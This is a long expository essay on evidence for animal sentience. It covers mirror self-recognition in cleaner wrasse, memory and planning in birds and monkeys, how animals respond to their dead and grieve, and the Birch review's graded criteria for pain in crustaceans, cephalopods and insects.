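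De Waal took the possible irritation seriously because some macaques, which normally fail the mark test, have used a mirror to groom around implants in their heads. Feeling the implants while seeing them may have helped the macaques connect the reflection with their own bodies. The wrasse did not scrape when the injected mark was transparent, so the injection alone did not cause the scraping, but the brown mark might not have worked without some sensation too. De Waal concluded that the fish seemed to be at the level of monkeys, not apes.

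Gallup and James Anderson asked for repeated studies, more animals and further controls. They wanted to know whether fish would start fighting their reflections again if someone moved the mirror, and whether fish without experience of mirrors would also scrape. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, tried to answer them with new fish:

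| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Brown throat mark, with a mirror | 14 of 14 fish scraped their throats |
| Blue or green throat mark, with a mirror | None of 6 scraped |
| Mark injected more deeply | Fish scraped about as often with or without a mirror |
| Marked fish facing another marked fish through glass | None of 6 scraped |
| Mirror moved to the other end of the tank | None of 6 became aggressive |
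| Brown mark, no earlier experience of mirrors | 5 of 9 scraped within two hours, but less often |

The fish behind glass are good evidence against the idea that seeing any wrasse with a parasite makes a fish scrape. The deep injections suggest that a fish that clearly feels a mark scrapes with or without a mirror. But perhaps the ordinary injection caused a sensation too faint to make a fish scrape until it also saw something like a parasite. The results from the fish without mirror experience are harder to explain. If fish must learn what a mirror does before they can recognise themselves, more than half of these fish learned surprisingly fast. Kohda and colleagues suggest that two hours in a small tank may have been long enough, but they had no data on how unmarked fish behave in that time.

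*Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (Kohda, Bshary and colleagues, 2023) reports tests with photographs, which, unlike a reflection, cannot copy a fish's movements. Before the fish had used a mirror, they attacked photographs of themselves and of strangers about equally often. After they had passed the mark test, they made an average of 1.4 aggressive movements in five minutes towards their own picture and 20.2 towards a stranger's. They were evidently recognising the face, because a picture of their own face on a stranger's body provoked 2.1 aggressive movements and a stranger's face on their own body provoked 19.0.

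The wrasse may simply have learned that the fish in the mirror was a harmless neighbour. To test this, the researchers showed eight fish a photograph of a familiar neighbour that had "left" and then returned. A neighbour's return usually makes a wrasse more aggressive. The fish made 9.1 aggressive movements towards the neighbour and 1.5 towards their own face.

They also showed each of eight unmarked fish a photograph of itself with a brown mark added to the throat. Six scraped their own throats, though they had no mark to feel. None scraped after seeing an unmarked picture of itself or a marked picture of a neighbour. This is the best answer to de Waal's worry about irritation, but it rests on only 22 scrapes. One fish made 14 of them, and three of the six that passed scraped only once.

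Together, the experiments make it likely that these fish connect the image with their own bodies. But all three studies came from the same research group in Osaka, and Gallup and Anderson had asked for positive results from different laboratories.

The 2019 study concluded that wrasse could pass the mark test without being self-aware. By 2023, Kohda and colleagues suggested that the fish have a mental image of their own face and are aware of their own mental states. The photographs support the first claim much better than the second, since a fish could know what its face looks like without ever thinking about what it wants or believes. Similarly, a chimpanzee that touches a red mark shows that it knows where its body is in the mirror, but not that it reflects on its own thoughts.

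### Why an animal might fail

All of Kohda and colleagues' wrasse would have failed the mirror test if the marks had all been blue. Wrasse can presumably see blue, but a blue spot doesn't look like a parasite, so the fish had no reason to remove it. A chimpanzee that ignores a red spot may likewise not care about it.

Other animals may be unable to see the mark clearly, or may avoid looking at the "stranger" for long enough to notice the mark. Sight may also be the wrong sense to test in dogs. De Waal cites an experiment in which dogs sniffed their own urine for longer when a new smell had been added than they sniffed either their ordinary urine or the new smell alone. The dogs seemed to notice that their own scent had changed, an ability that a mirror test would not have revealed.

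An animal that fails the mirror test may still know that its reflection isn't another animal. When researchers let capuchin monkeys face either a mirror or an unfamiliar monkey, females made about 38 times as much eye contact with the reflection as with the stranger. Capuchins don't recognise themselves the way chimpanzees do, but they seem to know that the reflection isn't a stranger. De Waal therefore thinks that self-awareness comes in degrees and that every animal needs some of it, as a monkey does when it judges whether a branch will carry its weight.

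### Remembering, planning and being unsure

An animal that recognises its reflection might still be unable to remember past events. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested whether western scrub jays can remember what they hid, where they hid it and how long ago. The jays stored peanuts and wax worms in trays of sand. They preferred fresh worms to peanuts, but learned that worms go bad within 124 hours.

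The jays stored worms and peanuts 120 hours apart and were allowed to search four hours after the second storing. They searched first where they had hidden the worms if they had stored those more recently, but where they had hidden the peanuts if the worms were five days old. The experimenters had removed all the food and changed the sand, so the jays could not have been following a smell.

Clayton and Dickinson also tested whether the jays were just searching wherever they had last stored food, or had forgotten where they put the worms. They gave other jays the same schedule but always replaced old worms with fresh ones during training. Those jays looked for worms even after 124 hours, so they had evidently not forgotten them and weren't simply going to the latest hiding place.

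A jay could judge how long ago it hid worms by how faint the memory is, and learn that worms it remembers only faintly aren't worth digging for. It could do this without any sense of reliving the day it hid them, which is why Clayton and Dickinson called the ability "episodic-like" memory. People often know facts about the past without reliving it. You may know that you bought milk on Tuesday without being able to picture the shop.

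Markus Boeckle and colleagues tested planning in New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in the wild. In their experiment, published in 2020, a crow saw a device with food in it. Five minutes later, the crow had to choose the right tool from five objects, with nothing to use it on. It got access to the device ten minutes after that.

The simplest explanation of a correct choice is that the crow picks whatever has brought it food before. The researchers therefore used more than one kind of device, each needing a different tool, and put tools that had worked on other devices among the five objects. They also included a less attractive piece of food that the crow could eat at once. The crows usually chose the tool that fitted the device they had just seen.

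This rules out a general liking for useful tools. But a crow could also learn a separate association for each device, so that seeing one device made one tool attractive for the next few minutes. It would then not need to imagine the future. Brain recordings can help distinguish such habits from imagination. They support Edward Tolman's old suspicion that a rat pausing in a maze is trying out the routes in its head, though even that might happen without conscious experience.

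Robert Hampton, who wrote the critique of the macaque cueing study, had tested in 2001 whether monkeys know when they remember something. He showed two rhesus macaques a picture and, after a delay, usually let them choose whether to take a memory test. On the other trials, they had to take it. The monkeys got a peanut for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. If they declined the test, they got an ordinary food pellet, which monkeys like less than peanuts.

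Hampton's monkeys were more accurate when they chose to take the test than when they had to take it. In similar experiments, an animal can often see the problem before it decides whether to skip it, so it might learn to avoid the pictures that usually lead to mistakes. Hampton made his monkeys decide before the test pictures appeared. On some trials he showed them no picture to remember, and they declined the test much more often.

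The monkeys were therefore probably using something about their own memory, perhaps only the strength of a memory signal, which could guide a choice without awareness. Higher-order theories treat monitoring one's own mind as a marker of consciousness, so on those theories Hampton's result is evidence that monkeys have experiences. On other theories, it is mainly evidence of what monkeys can do with their memories.

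### Intelligence and suffering

None of these tests measured whether anything felt good or bad to the animal. The work on blindsight, hidden stars and crows' neurons is about sight, and an animal could see without minding what it sees. The wrasse test comes closest, since the fish scraped off something that looked harmful, but a fish might do that without any unpleasant feeling.

Some abilities, including several that underlie the idea of unlimited associative learning, are still evidence of experience because people seem to need awareness for them. This is a reason to look for those abilities rather than rank species by how clever they are. An excellent memory for hiding places would be weak evidence that an animal feels pain if people could have such a memory without being aware of anything.

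Poor results are even less informative. Macaques fail the ordinary mark test and cleaner wrasse pass it, yet we have better evidence from brains and behaviour that macaques feel pain. Using the test to decide which animals need anaesthetic would deny it to macaques.

Intelligence may affect how an animal that can suffer does so. Memories of particular events may make trauma last, and an animal that can plan might suffer more when it is caged with nothing to do. But the pain of an injury does not seem to depend on these abilities, and human babies appear to feel it long before they can plan or recognise themselves in a mirror.

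## Studying how animals respond to their dead

An animal that is healthy, well fed and free might still suffer because a companion has died. If so, anyone who kills or removes one animal may also harm those it leaves behind. The main source of evidence on such suffering is comparative thanatology, the study of how different species respond to the dead and dying. Much of it consists of sightings of animals touching, guarding or carrying a body, behaviour that many people take as a sign of grief.

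The argument from such a sighting to a moral conclusion usually goes like this:

1. An animal that keeps attending to a dead companion was attached to it.
2. Losing a companion it was attached to is painful for the animal.
3. The animal is therefore capable of a kind of suffering that matters morally.

Anyone who thinks suffering matters will accept that an animal's grief matters morally if the animal really feels pain at the loss. But an animal can pay attention to a dead body for reasons unrelated to attachment, and an attached animal might change its behaviour after a loss without feeling anything.

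### Whales and dolphins with their dead

Since the 1960s, researchers have used the word "epimeletic", meaning caregiving, for whales and dolphins that support a distressed or dead companion. Bearzi, Kerem and colleagues (2018), in *Whale and dolphin behavioural responses to dead conspecifics*, avoided the word because it implies altruism and empathy, which may be absent. They used "postmortem attentive behaviour" instead, meaning behaviour directed at a dead member of the same species. The term covers gentle and rough touching, holding a body at the surface, pushing it under and carrying it. It also covers sexual arousal, including a male's attempts to mate with a dead female, which few people would call caring.

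Bearzi and colleagues collected reports from 1970 to 2016, leaving out mass strandings, infanticide and captive animals in conditions unlike the wild. They found 78 records, from 20 of the 88 living species of whales, dolphins and porpoises. Of these, 72 (92.3%) involved the dolphin family, which includes killer whales and pilot whales. One involved baleen whales, with humpbacks attending an adult male that may have died while competing with other males.

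The dead animal was a calf in 63 of the records. Observers knew the sex of the attending animals in 28, and three quarters of these involved adult females with dead calves or juveniles. We would expect this if the mother-calf bond explained the behaviour, but observers knew that the attending animal was the mother in only 9% of cases.

Males behaved differently. Two carried dead calves while females were present. Males of some dolphin species kill calves, so Bearzi and colleagues could not rule out that a male sometimes carries a calf it has killed. The other five records with adult males all involved sexual behaviour towards a dead adult or subadult.

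They also tested whether brain size predicted which families had any records, using two measures that adjust for body size. Residual brain size is how far a species' brain is above or below the size expected for its body mass, based on a curve fitted to whales and dolphins. The encephalisation quotient divides brain mass by a fixed formula, 0.12 times body mass to the power of two thirds. Four of the five families with larger brains than the curve predicted had at least one record, compared with one of the seven with smaller brains. The encephalisation quotient predicted this no better than a model that ignored brain size.

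Bearzi and colleagues connect the first result with the "social brain" hypothesis, which holds that large brains evolved partly to cope with complex social lives. Animals with lasting bonds would then tend to have both larger brains and more reason to stay with their dead. This is plausible, but 12 families are a small sample. If brain size made no difference, at least four of the five families with records would still be in the large-brained group about 5% of the time. At least two of those four had only a single record, and without one of those records the figure would be 15%. Killer whales and sperm whales also fit the hypothesis poorly, because both are highly social and well studied but have few records.

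### Allowing for how much people look

People have watched some species far more than others. Nobody has ever identified certain beaked whales alive at sea, so a lack of records tells us nothing about how they treat their dead. To allow for this, Bearzi and colleagues counted the Google Scholar results for each species' scientific name and calculated an index:

*index = number of records ÷ log₁₀(number of results)*

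An invented pair of species shows what the logarithm does:

| | Records | Results | Records per 1,000 results | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| Species B | 20 | 10,000 | 2 | 20 ÷ 4 = 5 |

Species B has been studied ten times as much and has ten times as many records, so these figures give no reason to think that the two species treat their dead differently. But B's index is 7.5 times as high, because ten times as many results add only 1 to the logarithm.

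Grouping species has the same effect. Ten species with the same counts as A would together have 20 records and 10,000 results, so their family would score 5, although each species scores 0.67. The dolphin family, with 37 species, has an index of 14.19, about 20 times the 0.72 of the beluga and narwhal family. If we undo the logarithm, dolphins have only about three times as many records per result. Chance could explain much of that remaining difference, since belugas and narwhals have three records between them.

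The brain-size result does not depend on the index, because it uses only whether a family had any record. But a well-studied family has more chances to produce a record. Research effort alone predicted records less well than brain size did, but there were too few families to test the two together.

The most useful figures would be how many deaths the observers could have witnessed and how often the survivors stayed with the body. The number of papers about a species is a poor substitute. Humpback dolphins in Hong Kong, where an exceptional number of calves die, account for 17 of the 78 records. Observers there recorded seven cases in six months, after only four confirmed cases in the previous ten years. The dolphins may have behaved just as before but had more dead calves to attend to.

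Observers on boats are also more likely to see an animal with a body that floats than with one that has sunk. Newborn bottlenose dolphins tend to float, while the bodies of humpbacks and their close relatives tend to sink. Killer whales often tow away the baleen whale calves they kill, so the mother has no body to attend. In 73% of the 78 records, people removed the carcass, so we cannot know how long the animal would have stayed.

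Selective reporting adds to the problem. *Death is common, so is understanding it* (Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró, 2020) discusses an example from two other researchers, in which scientists report a whale that carries her dead calf for weeks but probably not one that lets her calf sink. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró add that the second whale is uninteresting only to someone looking for human-like grief.

Cameras that record whatever passes can reduce this bias. Bersacola, McLennan and colleagues (2025), in *Camera Traps Document Infant Corpse Carrying Behaviour in Multiple Unhabituated Chimpanzee Populations*, report an average of 0.46 cases a year of chimpanzees carrying dead infants, compared with 0.20 in communities that people watched directly. The median carry in the camera footage lasted seven days. But cameras are more likely to record a mother who carries a body for a week than one who drops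 it after an hour, so seven days is probably longer than the typical carry.

### Why else an animal might stay with a body

A dolphin that seems dead may only be unconscious, and it could recover if others hold it at the surface to breathe. A mother who lifts a limp calf may therefore be trying to rescue it, even if she has no idea what death is. Rescue explains less well why some dolphins carry a body until it rots, or why one carried only a severed head.

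Some of these animals may never recognise that the calf has died, or they may register the change but be unable to stop caring for it. A captive beluga whose dead calf had been taken away carried her own placenta. When her keepers removed that too, she carried a buoy for several months. She can hardly have mistaken a buoy for a living calf. Bearzi and colleagues suggest that attachment made it hard for her to let go, but her carrying the buoy also suggests that a mother's urge to carry something need not be directed at a particular individual.

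Sexual interest can also keep an animal at a body. Inagaki, Okuda and colleagues (2026), in *Mating Attempts and Sustained Interest Behaviors of Wild Boars*, left a culled female boar in a Japanese plantation to see which scavengers would come. An adult male visited her 12 times between 6 and 18 October 2023. On the first day he mounted her for a total of 12 minutes. On later visits he sniffed the carcass, stepped on it and rested beside it, but did not eat any of it. Nobody knew whether he had met her alive. If she had been his long-term companion, a film of him lying next to her would have looked like mourning.

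Some responses to the dead can be explained even more simply. In 1958 E. O. Wilson and two colleagues showed that ants will remove from the nest anything treated with oleic acid, a chemical that dead ants give off. The ants removed even live, moving ants treated with it. Monsó (2019) writes in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* that ants recognise dead individuals but do not recognise them *as* dead.

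Simple cues may explain some of how monkeys respond to their dead. *On the nature of grief* (Dashti and Goncalves, 2026) cites experiments in which baboons groomed any object that had fur. A baboon grooming her dead infant could therefore be responding to the fur rather than the loss.

*Post-mortem infant-directed behaviours in wild Guinea baboons* (Avilés de Diego, Dal Pesco and Fischer, 2026) gives the total number of deaths, which the whale records lack. In more than 11 years in Senegal, the researchers saw baboons interact with the body after 22 of 64 infant deaths. Carrying lasted a median of one day and never more than five. At first mothers usually held the body carefully and groomed it. Later they carried it in one hand or in the mouth, or dragged it so that its head knocked against stones. In six cases a baboon, usually the mother, ate part of the body, and one mother groomed, carried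 and ate from the same infant in a single day.

None of the baboons showed signs of distress, such as the calls they make when frightened or separated. Avilés de Diego and colleagues conclude that the mothers were responding to cues, and that a body prompts care while it looks like an infant but begins to look like food as it decays and loses these features.

This explanation fits the order of events well, but it challenges the idea that the mothers understood death more than the idea that they were attached to their infants. Avilés de Diego and colleagues themselves think that baboon mothers become strongly attached soon after birth and that an infant's features strengthen the attachment. A calm face is also weak evidence that a mother feels nothing.

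Responding only to particular dead individuals would be better evidence of attachment than merely paying attention to a body. In 1973 J. Kaplan presented squirrel monkey mothers with the bodies of their own infants and of other mothers' infants. Mothers whose infants had lived longer were more likely to react emotionally only to their own. This cannot easily be explained by fur or a baby's face, which the other infants also had. African elephants, however, showed as much interest in the bones of strangers as in those of relatives. They clearly care about elephant bones, but the experiment gives no sign that this is because of a bond with the dead animal.

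### Tahlequah

In July 2018, a killer whale known as J35 or Tahlequah gave birth off the Pacific coast of North America, and her calf died half an hour later. In Scientific American's *The Orca’s Sorrow*, the anthropologist Barbara King describes how she carried the body on her head for 17 days and about 1,000 miles, diving deep to fetch it whenever it slipped off. (Dashti and Goncalves give the distance as over 1,000 kilometres.)

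King considers this a clear case of grief. She looks for changes in a survivor's behaviour that indicate intense distress, such as eating or sleeping abnormally, withdrawing from others or crying out near the body. When one of her own cats sat staring from a distance at its dead sister, she would not say that it was grieving, because it showed no sign of grief.

The rival explanations do not account for all of Tahlequah's behaviour. She may have been trying to revive the calf in the first hours, but that is unlikely by the seventeenth day. Sexual interest is implausible. The hormones that follow birth and the presence of a calf-shaped object could explain much of her behaviour, and the beluga with the buoy shows how far such an urge can go. But Tahlequah repeatedly made a great effort to retrieve the same body, so attachment seems the best explanation, although she had known this calf for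 only half an hour and may have been attached to it simply because it was her newborn.

There is much less evidence that the loss was painful for Tahlequah. King's account includes no stress hormone measurements or comparison with a mother whose calf had lived. She bases her case for distress mainly on the carrying, which is the behaviour we are trying to explain. King also mentions that other females formed a tight circle around Tahlequah for at least two hours, and interprets this as emotional attunement. But the same essay describes wild turkeys circling a dead cat in Massachusetts, which biologists attributed to curiosity.

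Tahlequah became famous because her behavior was unusual, so we can learn little from her case about how killer whales normally respond to a death. It is reasonable to think she was grieving, but much of the support for that comes from what we know about loss in other mammals.

### What happens after the loss

Dashti and Goncalves think an animal's behavior in the weeks after a loss is better evidence of grief than its treatment of the body. They define grief as a prolonged response to the loss of a close bond through death or separation. It typically has an active phase, when the animal calls and searches, and a passive phase, when it withdraws and has less appetite. Grief ends when the animal forms new bonds or stops treating the lost animal as a possible companion.

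The idea of two phases comes from experiments in the 1960s in which researchers separated infant monkeys from their mothers. The infants first called and moved about much more than usual, which the researchers named "protest". Many then huddled and became inactive, which the researchers named "despair". These infants were not just tired, because they reacted quickly to food and became normal again when their mothers returned. Antidepressants prevented or reversed the response. However, only about a quarter of infants showed the full pattern, and bonnet macaques, which grow up with several friendly "aunts", rarely reached despair.

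Prairie voles, small rodents that live in pairs, provide the best evidence that the response depends on the bond. Males became more passive under stress after losing a female partner, but not after losing a brother. Blocking the receptors for one stress hormone prevented this passivity, although the males still preferred their partner. About 30% of males housed with a female never come to prefer her, and in one experiment males without a bond did not search for their missing partner's scent as bonded males did. Zebra finches that lost their mates had higher levels of a stress hormone, which returned to normal when the old mate came back but not when a new one arrived.

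This strongly suggests that breaking a bond has a specific and probably unpleasant effect on these animals. Passivity alone would be weak evidence of that, since fruit flies also become passive after shocks they cannot escape. However, the missing voles and finches were alive, so the experiments tested responses to absence rather than death.

Anne Engh and her colleagues studied deaths among wild chacma baboons in Botswana, mostly caused by leopards and lions. According to Dashti and Goncalves's account of this 2006 study, 22 females who had lost a mother, sibling or offspring had more stress hormones in their droppings in the month after the death than in the month before. Matched females who had not lost a close relative showed no such rise, even though many females had witnessed attacks, so fear of predators does not explain the difference.

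The bereaved baboons' stress hormones were back to normal by the second month. Over three months, their average number of grooming partners rose from 1.86 to 3.79, whereas grieving people often withdraw from others. Engh and her colleagues thought the baboons were making up for the companion they had lost. But a baboon who loses a close relative also loses an ally, so the stress could have come from a weaker position in the group rather than from missing that individual, though either could feel bad.

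In *Macaque mothers’ responses to the deaths of their infants*, Johnson, Talyigás and Carter (2025) looked for behavioural signs of grief. They followed 11 rhesus macaque mothers whose infants had died on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico, and 11 unrelated females of similar age without infants. From research on people, they predicted that bereaved mothers would rest more, eat less, groom less and show more signs of stress, such as scratching and pacing.

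None of this happened. The only difference was that bereaved mothers rested *less* in the first two weeks. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the mothers were in the protest phase, but they proposed this after seeing the result and had not measured whether the mothers were more active in general. They also compared each of four behaviours in five ways. With 20 comparisons at the usual significance threshold, we would expect about one to look significant even if bereavement changed nothing.

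The study is also weak evidence that macaques do not grieve. With only 11 pairs, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The infants died at a median age of nine days, perhaps before a strong bond had formed. Staff remove every corpse they find on the island, and only two mothers carried their infant's body, both for less than two days.

The study's main strength was that it compared bereaved mothers with other females who had no infant. This largely avoids a problem with earlier research, which compared 18 bonnet macaque mothers with themselves before and after their infants died. After the deaths, the mothers called and scratched more, had fewer neighbours and received less grooming. These changes looked like grief, but monkeys are drawn to babies, so a mother who loses hers also loses visitors. Alecia Carter, who co-wrote the rhesus study, had pointed out with Elise Huchard that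 a grieving mother should *give* less grooming, while a mother who has merely become less popular should *receive* less, as the bonnet macaques did.

There is also some evidence that separation, rather than death, upsets mothers. Avilés de Diego and colleagues cite Barbary macaques that stayed silent while they could carry their dead infants but made long contact calls after people took the bodies away. Surveys of pet owners are inconclusive. In two, surviving dogs and cats changed their behaviour about as much whether or not they had seen the body. In a third, horses that had spent time with a dead companion showed fewer lasting changes than horses that had not. All three relied on owners' reports, and owners who notice changes may be more likely to take part.

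### Understanding death and grieving

A vole can miss its partner without any idea that the partner is dead, and people accept that very young children grieve before they understand death. Evidence of grief is therefore not evidence that an animal understands death. An animal might also understand death without grieving.

Psychologists who study children divide the concept of death into seven parts. The philosopher Monsó argues that only two are essential: the dead no longer do what living things do, and this cannot be reversed. An animal has her "minimal concept of death" if it expects a certain kind of being to move, eat or play, notices that a particular individual does not, and stops expecting it to. It doesn't have to know that everything dies, that it will die itself, or what causes death. She points out that if we discovered that some people would live for ever, the news that Smith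 had died would still mean the same thing.

Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró think that two assumptions have led researchers to underestimate how many animals understand death. The first, "intellectual anthropocentrism", is that an animal must understand death as humans do or not at all. The second, "emotional anthropocentrism", is that grief is the natural reaction to death. A monkey that knows a rival is dead may be pleased to move up the hierarchy. A hungry animal may see the body as food, and another may not care. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró suggest studying large predators, which mostly live alone and rarely feature in this research but see a great deal of death.

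They are right that the two questions are separate, but they predict that a concept of death is probably fairly common in nature based on animals' general abilities, with little direct evidence. Monsó lists nine kinds of behaviour that could count as evidence, including mourning over a body and eventually abandoning it. Almost every animal that stays with a body leaves it sooner or later, so abandonment alone is very weak evidence.

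A more useful item on her list is the effect of experience. If mothers learn what death is, those who have lost several infants should abandon a body sooner. The evidence so far is mixed. In one analysis of 104 published cases from 20 primate species, younger mothers were more likely to carry a dead infant. In another, of 43 cases from 18 species, older mothers carried them for longer. In a study of Japanese macaques that included 122 mothers who carried dead infants, age made no difference to how likely a mother was to carry one.

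Avilés de Diego and colleagues reject a concept of death in baboons because nothing they saw requires one to explain it. This reasoning is close to Morgan's canon, and it gives a reason to withhold the claim that baboons have the concept, not to deny it. Monsó proposes an experiment that could give better evidence. An animal would learn to get food from a device, which would then visibly break beyond repair. An animal that gave up at once would seem to grasp that the device had stopped working for good, whereas one that gave up after many failures might only have learned that it no longer gave food. Success would show that the animal had the abilities a concept of death needs, but not that it had ever applied them to a dead companion.

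The concept of death matters more for the ethics of killing. Some philosophers argue that painless killing does little or no harm to an animal that cannot understand death. Even if they are right, showing that an animal has a minimal concept of death would not settle how much painless killing harms it, because the animal could understand that others had died without realising that it would die too.

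### A better way to study grief

In a good study, researchers would start before any animal died, recording who spends time with whom and how much each animal normally eats, sleeps, calls and grooms. They would then film the survivors after every death in the group, whether they carried the body for a week or walked away. These records would include the total number of deaths, which the whale records lack, and would let researchers check whether closer companions react more strongly.

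Researchers should compare each bereaved animal with one in a similar position that has not been bereaved. They should choose the main measure and the period in advance, because a study that makes 20 comparisons is likely to find at least one difference by chance. Whoever scores the results should not know which animals are bereaved. Observers should leave the body where it is unless there is a pressing reason to take it, as Bearzi and colleagues recommend for whales and dolphins.

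To distinguish death from separation, researchers can compare survivors that keep the body, survivors whose companion has vanished and animals whose companion is away for a time. The table extends a test that Avilés de Diego and colleagues propose for stress hormones:

| What the animal responds to | Body present | Companion vanishes | Companion away for a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues from the body only | Attention, but no lasting stress | No change | No change |
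| Separation | Little stress until the body is gone | Stress | Stress until reunion |
| Death itself | Stress even with the body | Stress, if it can tell that the companion is dead | Little or brief stress |

The predictions do not perfectly distinguish animals that understand death from those that don't. A mother might be stressed because her infant does not respond, or because carrying it is hard work, without understanding that it is dead. An animal whose companion disappears may have no way of knowing whether the companion has died.

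Nobody should kill or separate animals to fill in the table. Some of the infant monkeys in the early separation experiments died. Natural deaths, medically necessary euthanasia and transfers zoos have already planned would provide cases more slowly but without adding harm.

Suppose that bereaved baboons were stressed for a month, in proportion to how close they had been to the dead animal, and that other tests made it likely that this felt bad to them. That would establish another way baboons can suffer and change how we count the harm of a cull. If each baboon shot left two close companions distressed for a month, counting only the harm to the dead animal would miss two months of suffering. Very intense grief might also suggest that baboons have a wider welfare range, the distance between the best and the worst they can feel. But it would not show that they matter more than animals that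 live alone.

A null result would be informative only if the study had many more than 11 pairs, older infants and a measure already known to detect distress in that species. Even then, it would show only that this kind of loss probably doesn't cause much lasting suffering in these animals. Octopuses mostly live alone and may have no companions to grieve for, but that is no reason to doubt that they feel pain when an arm is injured.

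## Reaching a verdict on a whole group of animals

Robyn Crook tested about 30 pygmy octopuses, but a government deciding whether to protect octopuses needs a judgement about the whole group. The UK government commissioned the 2021 review by Birch and colleagues to reach such a judgement on decapods and on cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses). Researchers have since applied the review's method to insects.

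### Eight criteria and a grade

In 1991, a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics published seven criteria for sentience, with vertebrates in mind. Birch and colleagues thought some were too narrow and others too easy to meet. One required opioid receptors, although an invertebrate might control pain with other chemicals. Another required only a response "functionally similar" to a human's, which a reflex might satisfy.

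They drew up eight criteria of their own, four about the nervous system and four about behaviour, and recorded how confident they were that each group of animals met each criterion. The table shows three of the ten groups. True crabs include shore crabs and edible crabs but not hermit crabs, and penaeid shrimps include the king prawns that many farms raise.

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Penaeid shrimps |
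|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Has nociceptors | Very high | High | High |
| 2. Has brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high | Low |
| 3. Has nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | High | Low | Low |
| 4. Drugs or the body's own chemicals change its response to harm, in a way consistent with pain | High | Very high | Medium |
| 5. Weighs harm against reward flexibly | Medium | Low | Low |
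| 6. Protects or tends the injured part of its body flexibly | Very high | Very high | Low |
| 7. Learns to associate harm with something neutral, or learns new ways to avoid it | Very high | High | Low |
| 8. Values a painkiller or anaesthetic when injured | High | Very low | Very low |

"Very high" confidence means the evidence left no reasonable doubt. "High" means the reviewers were convinced but some doubt remained, and "medium" means they had concerns about the evidence's reliability. "Low" means there was little evidence either way, and "very low" means the evidence was seriously inadequate or missing, so animals with a low rating may still meet the criterion.

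To reach an overall grade, the reviewers counted the criteria on which they had high or very high confidence.

| Criteria met | Evidence of sentience | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong | Octopuses (7) |
| 5–6 | Strong | True crabs (5) |
| 3–4 | Substantial | Cuttlefish (4), squid (4), hermit crabs and their relatives (3), clawed lobsters and crayfish (3) |
| 2 | Some | Spiny lobsters, caridean shrimps |
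| 0–1 | Sentience unknown or unlikely | Nautiluses (1), penaeid shrimps (1) |

The review's final chapter lists caridean shrimps among the groups with substantial evidence, but its own ratings put them one criterion short.

### From experiments to a grade

Octopuses have neurons that fire only when something harmful happens to an arm, and a brain that combines information from the eyes, arms, mouth and mantle. Recordings show that signals from an injury reach the brain, but nobody has traced them to the vertical lobe, the centre for learning and memory. Confidence that octopuses meet criterion 3 is therefore high, but not the highest rating. Criterion 5, trading harm against reward, gets a medium rating because the reviewers found no direct test of it in any cephalopod.

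The case that octopuses meet criteria 4 and 8 depends heavily on Crook's lidocaine experiment, which was small and lacked an important control. Without it, octopuses would probably meet five criteria and drop from "very strong" to "strong". They would still deserve legal protection under the scheme. But the top grade comes with the advice that there is "no urgent need for further research", which is odd when the grade probably depends on this experiment.

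Birch and colleagues had to infer their rating on nociceptors for true crabs, because nobody had yet conclusively recorded from a nociceptor in any decapod. But a crab, two lobsters and a crayfish all make proteins closely related to ones that detect harmful stimuli in other animals. Fruit flies that lack one of these, called "painless", stop avoiding harmful heat, pressure and chemicals. The 2024 recordings from shore crabs strengthened the inference.

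The "very high" rating for crabs on criterion 4 is more questionable. The reviewers accept that morphine may only have made crabs less responsive in general. But a drug's effect only has to be *consistent* with pain relief to meet the criterion, and sedation can be. We can therefore be almost certain that crabs meet the criterion and still learn little about whether they feel pain. Without criterion 4, crabs would meet four criteria and their grade would be "substantial".

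Penaeid shrimps have hardly been tested. Shrimp farms commonly cut off an eyestalk of breeding females to make them produce eggs, and in one study, shrimps swam less erratically afterwards if they had first received lidocaine. This evidence was rated medium, which doesn't count towards the grade. The shrimps clearly met only one criterion, having nociceptors, and most of the evidence for that came from other arthropods. Their grade is "unknown or unlikely", which can only mean unknown when so little testing has been done.

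### Flies outscore lobsters

*Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) applied the same criteria to six orders of insects. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six of the criteria, as did adult cockroaches and termites, which counted as strong evidence of pain. Adult bees, wasps and ants met four, which counted as "substantial" evidence. Adult butterflies, moths, grasshoppers and crickets also reached that grade, but beetles did not. Young cockroaches, young flies and caterpillars in their last stage of growth met three or four.

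Flies and cockroaches scored higher than true crabs, and twice as high as lobsters. The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* notes that some insects outscored animals that UK law recognises as sentient. Birch and Andrew Crump worked on both reviews, so the insect result is not an independent check on the method. But it gives anyone who accepted the method for lobsters a reason to accept it for flies.

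These grades don't show that flies are more likely to feel pain than bees. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023) points out that the two top groups both include heavily studied laboratory species, such as the fruit fly. The experiment in which bumblebees groomed a burnt antenna was published in 2024, too late for the review. If it persuaded reviewers that bees meet criterion 6, bees might move up to "strong", although bees themselves would not have changed.

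The 2023 review *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* used six behavioural criteria and found evidence for all of them in both crustaceans and insects. It found no evidence that any arthropod prefers a painkiller when injured. Spiders shed injured limbs and learn to avoid harm. For scorpions, the review found support only for avoidance learning, and for millipedes and horseshoe crabs it found no supporting studies.

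### What is wrong with counting

Birch and colleagues say their criteria are not equally important. They consider criterion 8 compelling in its own right, whereas nociceptors could only be a small part of the case. They decided against weighting the criteria numerically because the numbers would be partly arbitrary. But counting each criterion as one gives them all equal weight, which is no less arbitrary than other weightings.

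An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that meeting criterion 1 multiplies the odds of sentience by 1.1, criterion 2 by 1.5, criterion 3 by 1.2 and criterion 8 by 5. If the odds start even, an animal that meets criteria 1, 2 and 3 has a 0.66 probability of being sentient and gets a grade of "substantial". An animal that meets criterion 8, and hasn't been tested for any others, has a probability of 0.83 but gets the lowest grade.

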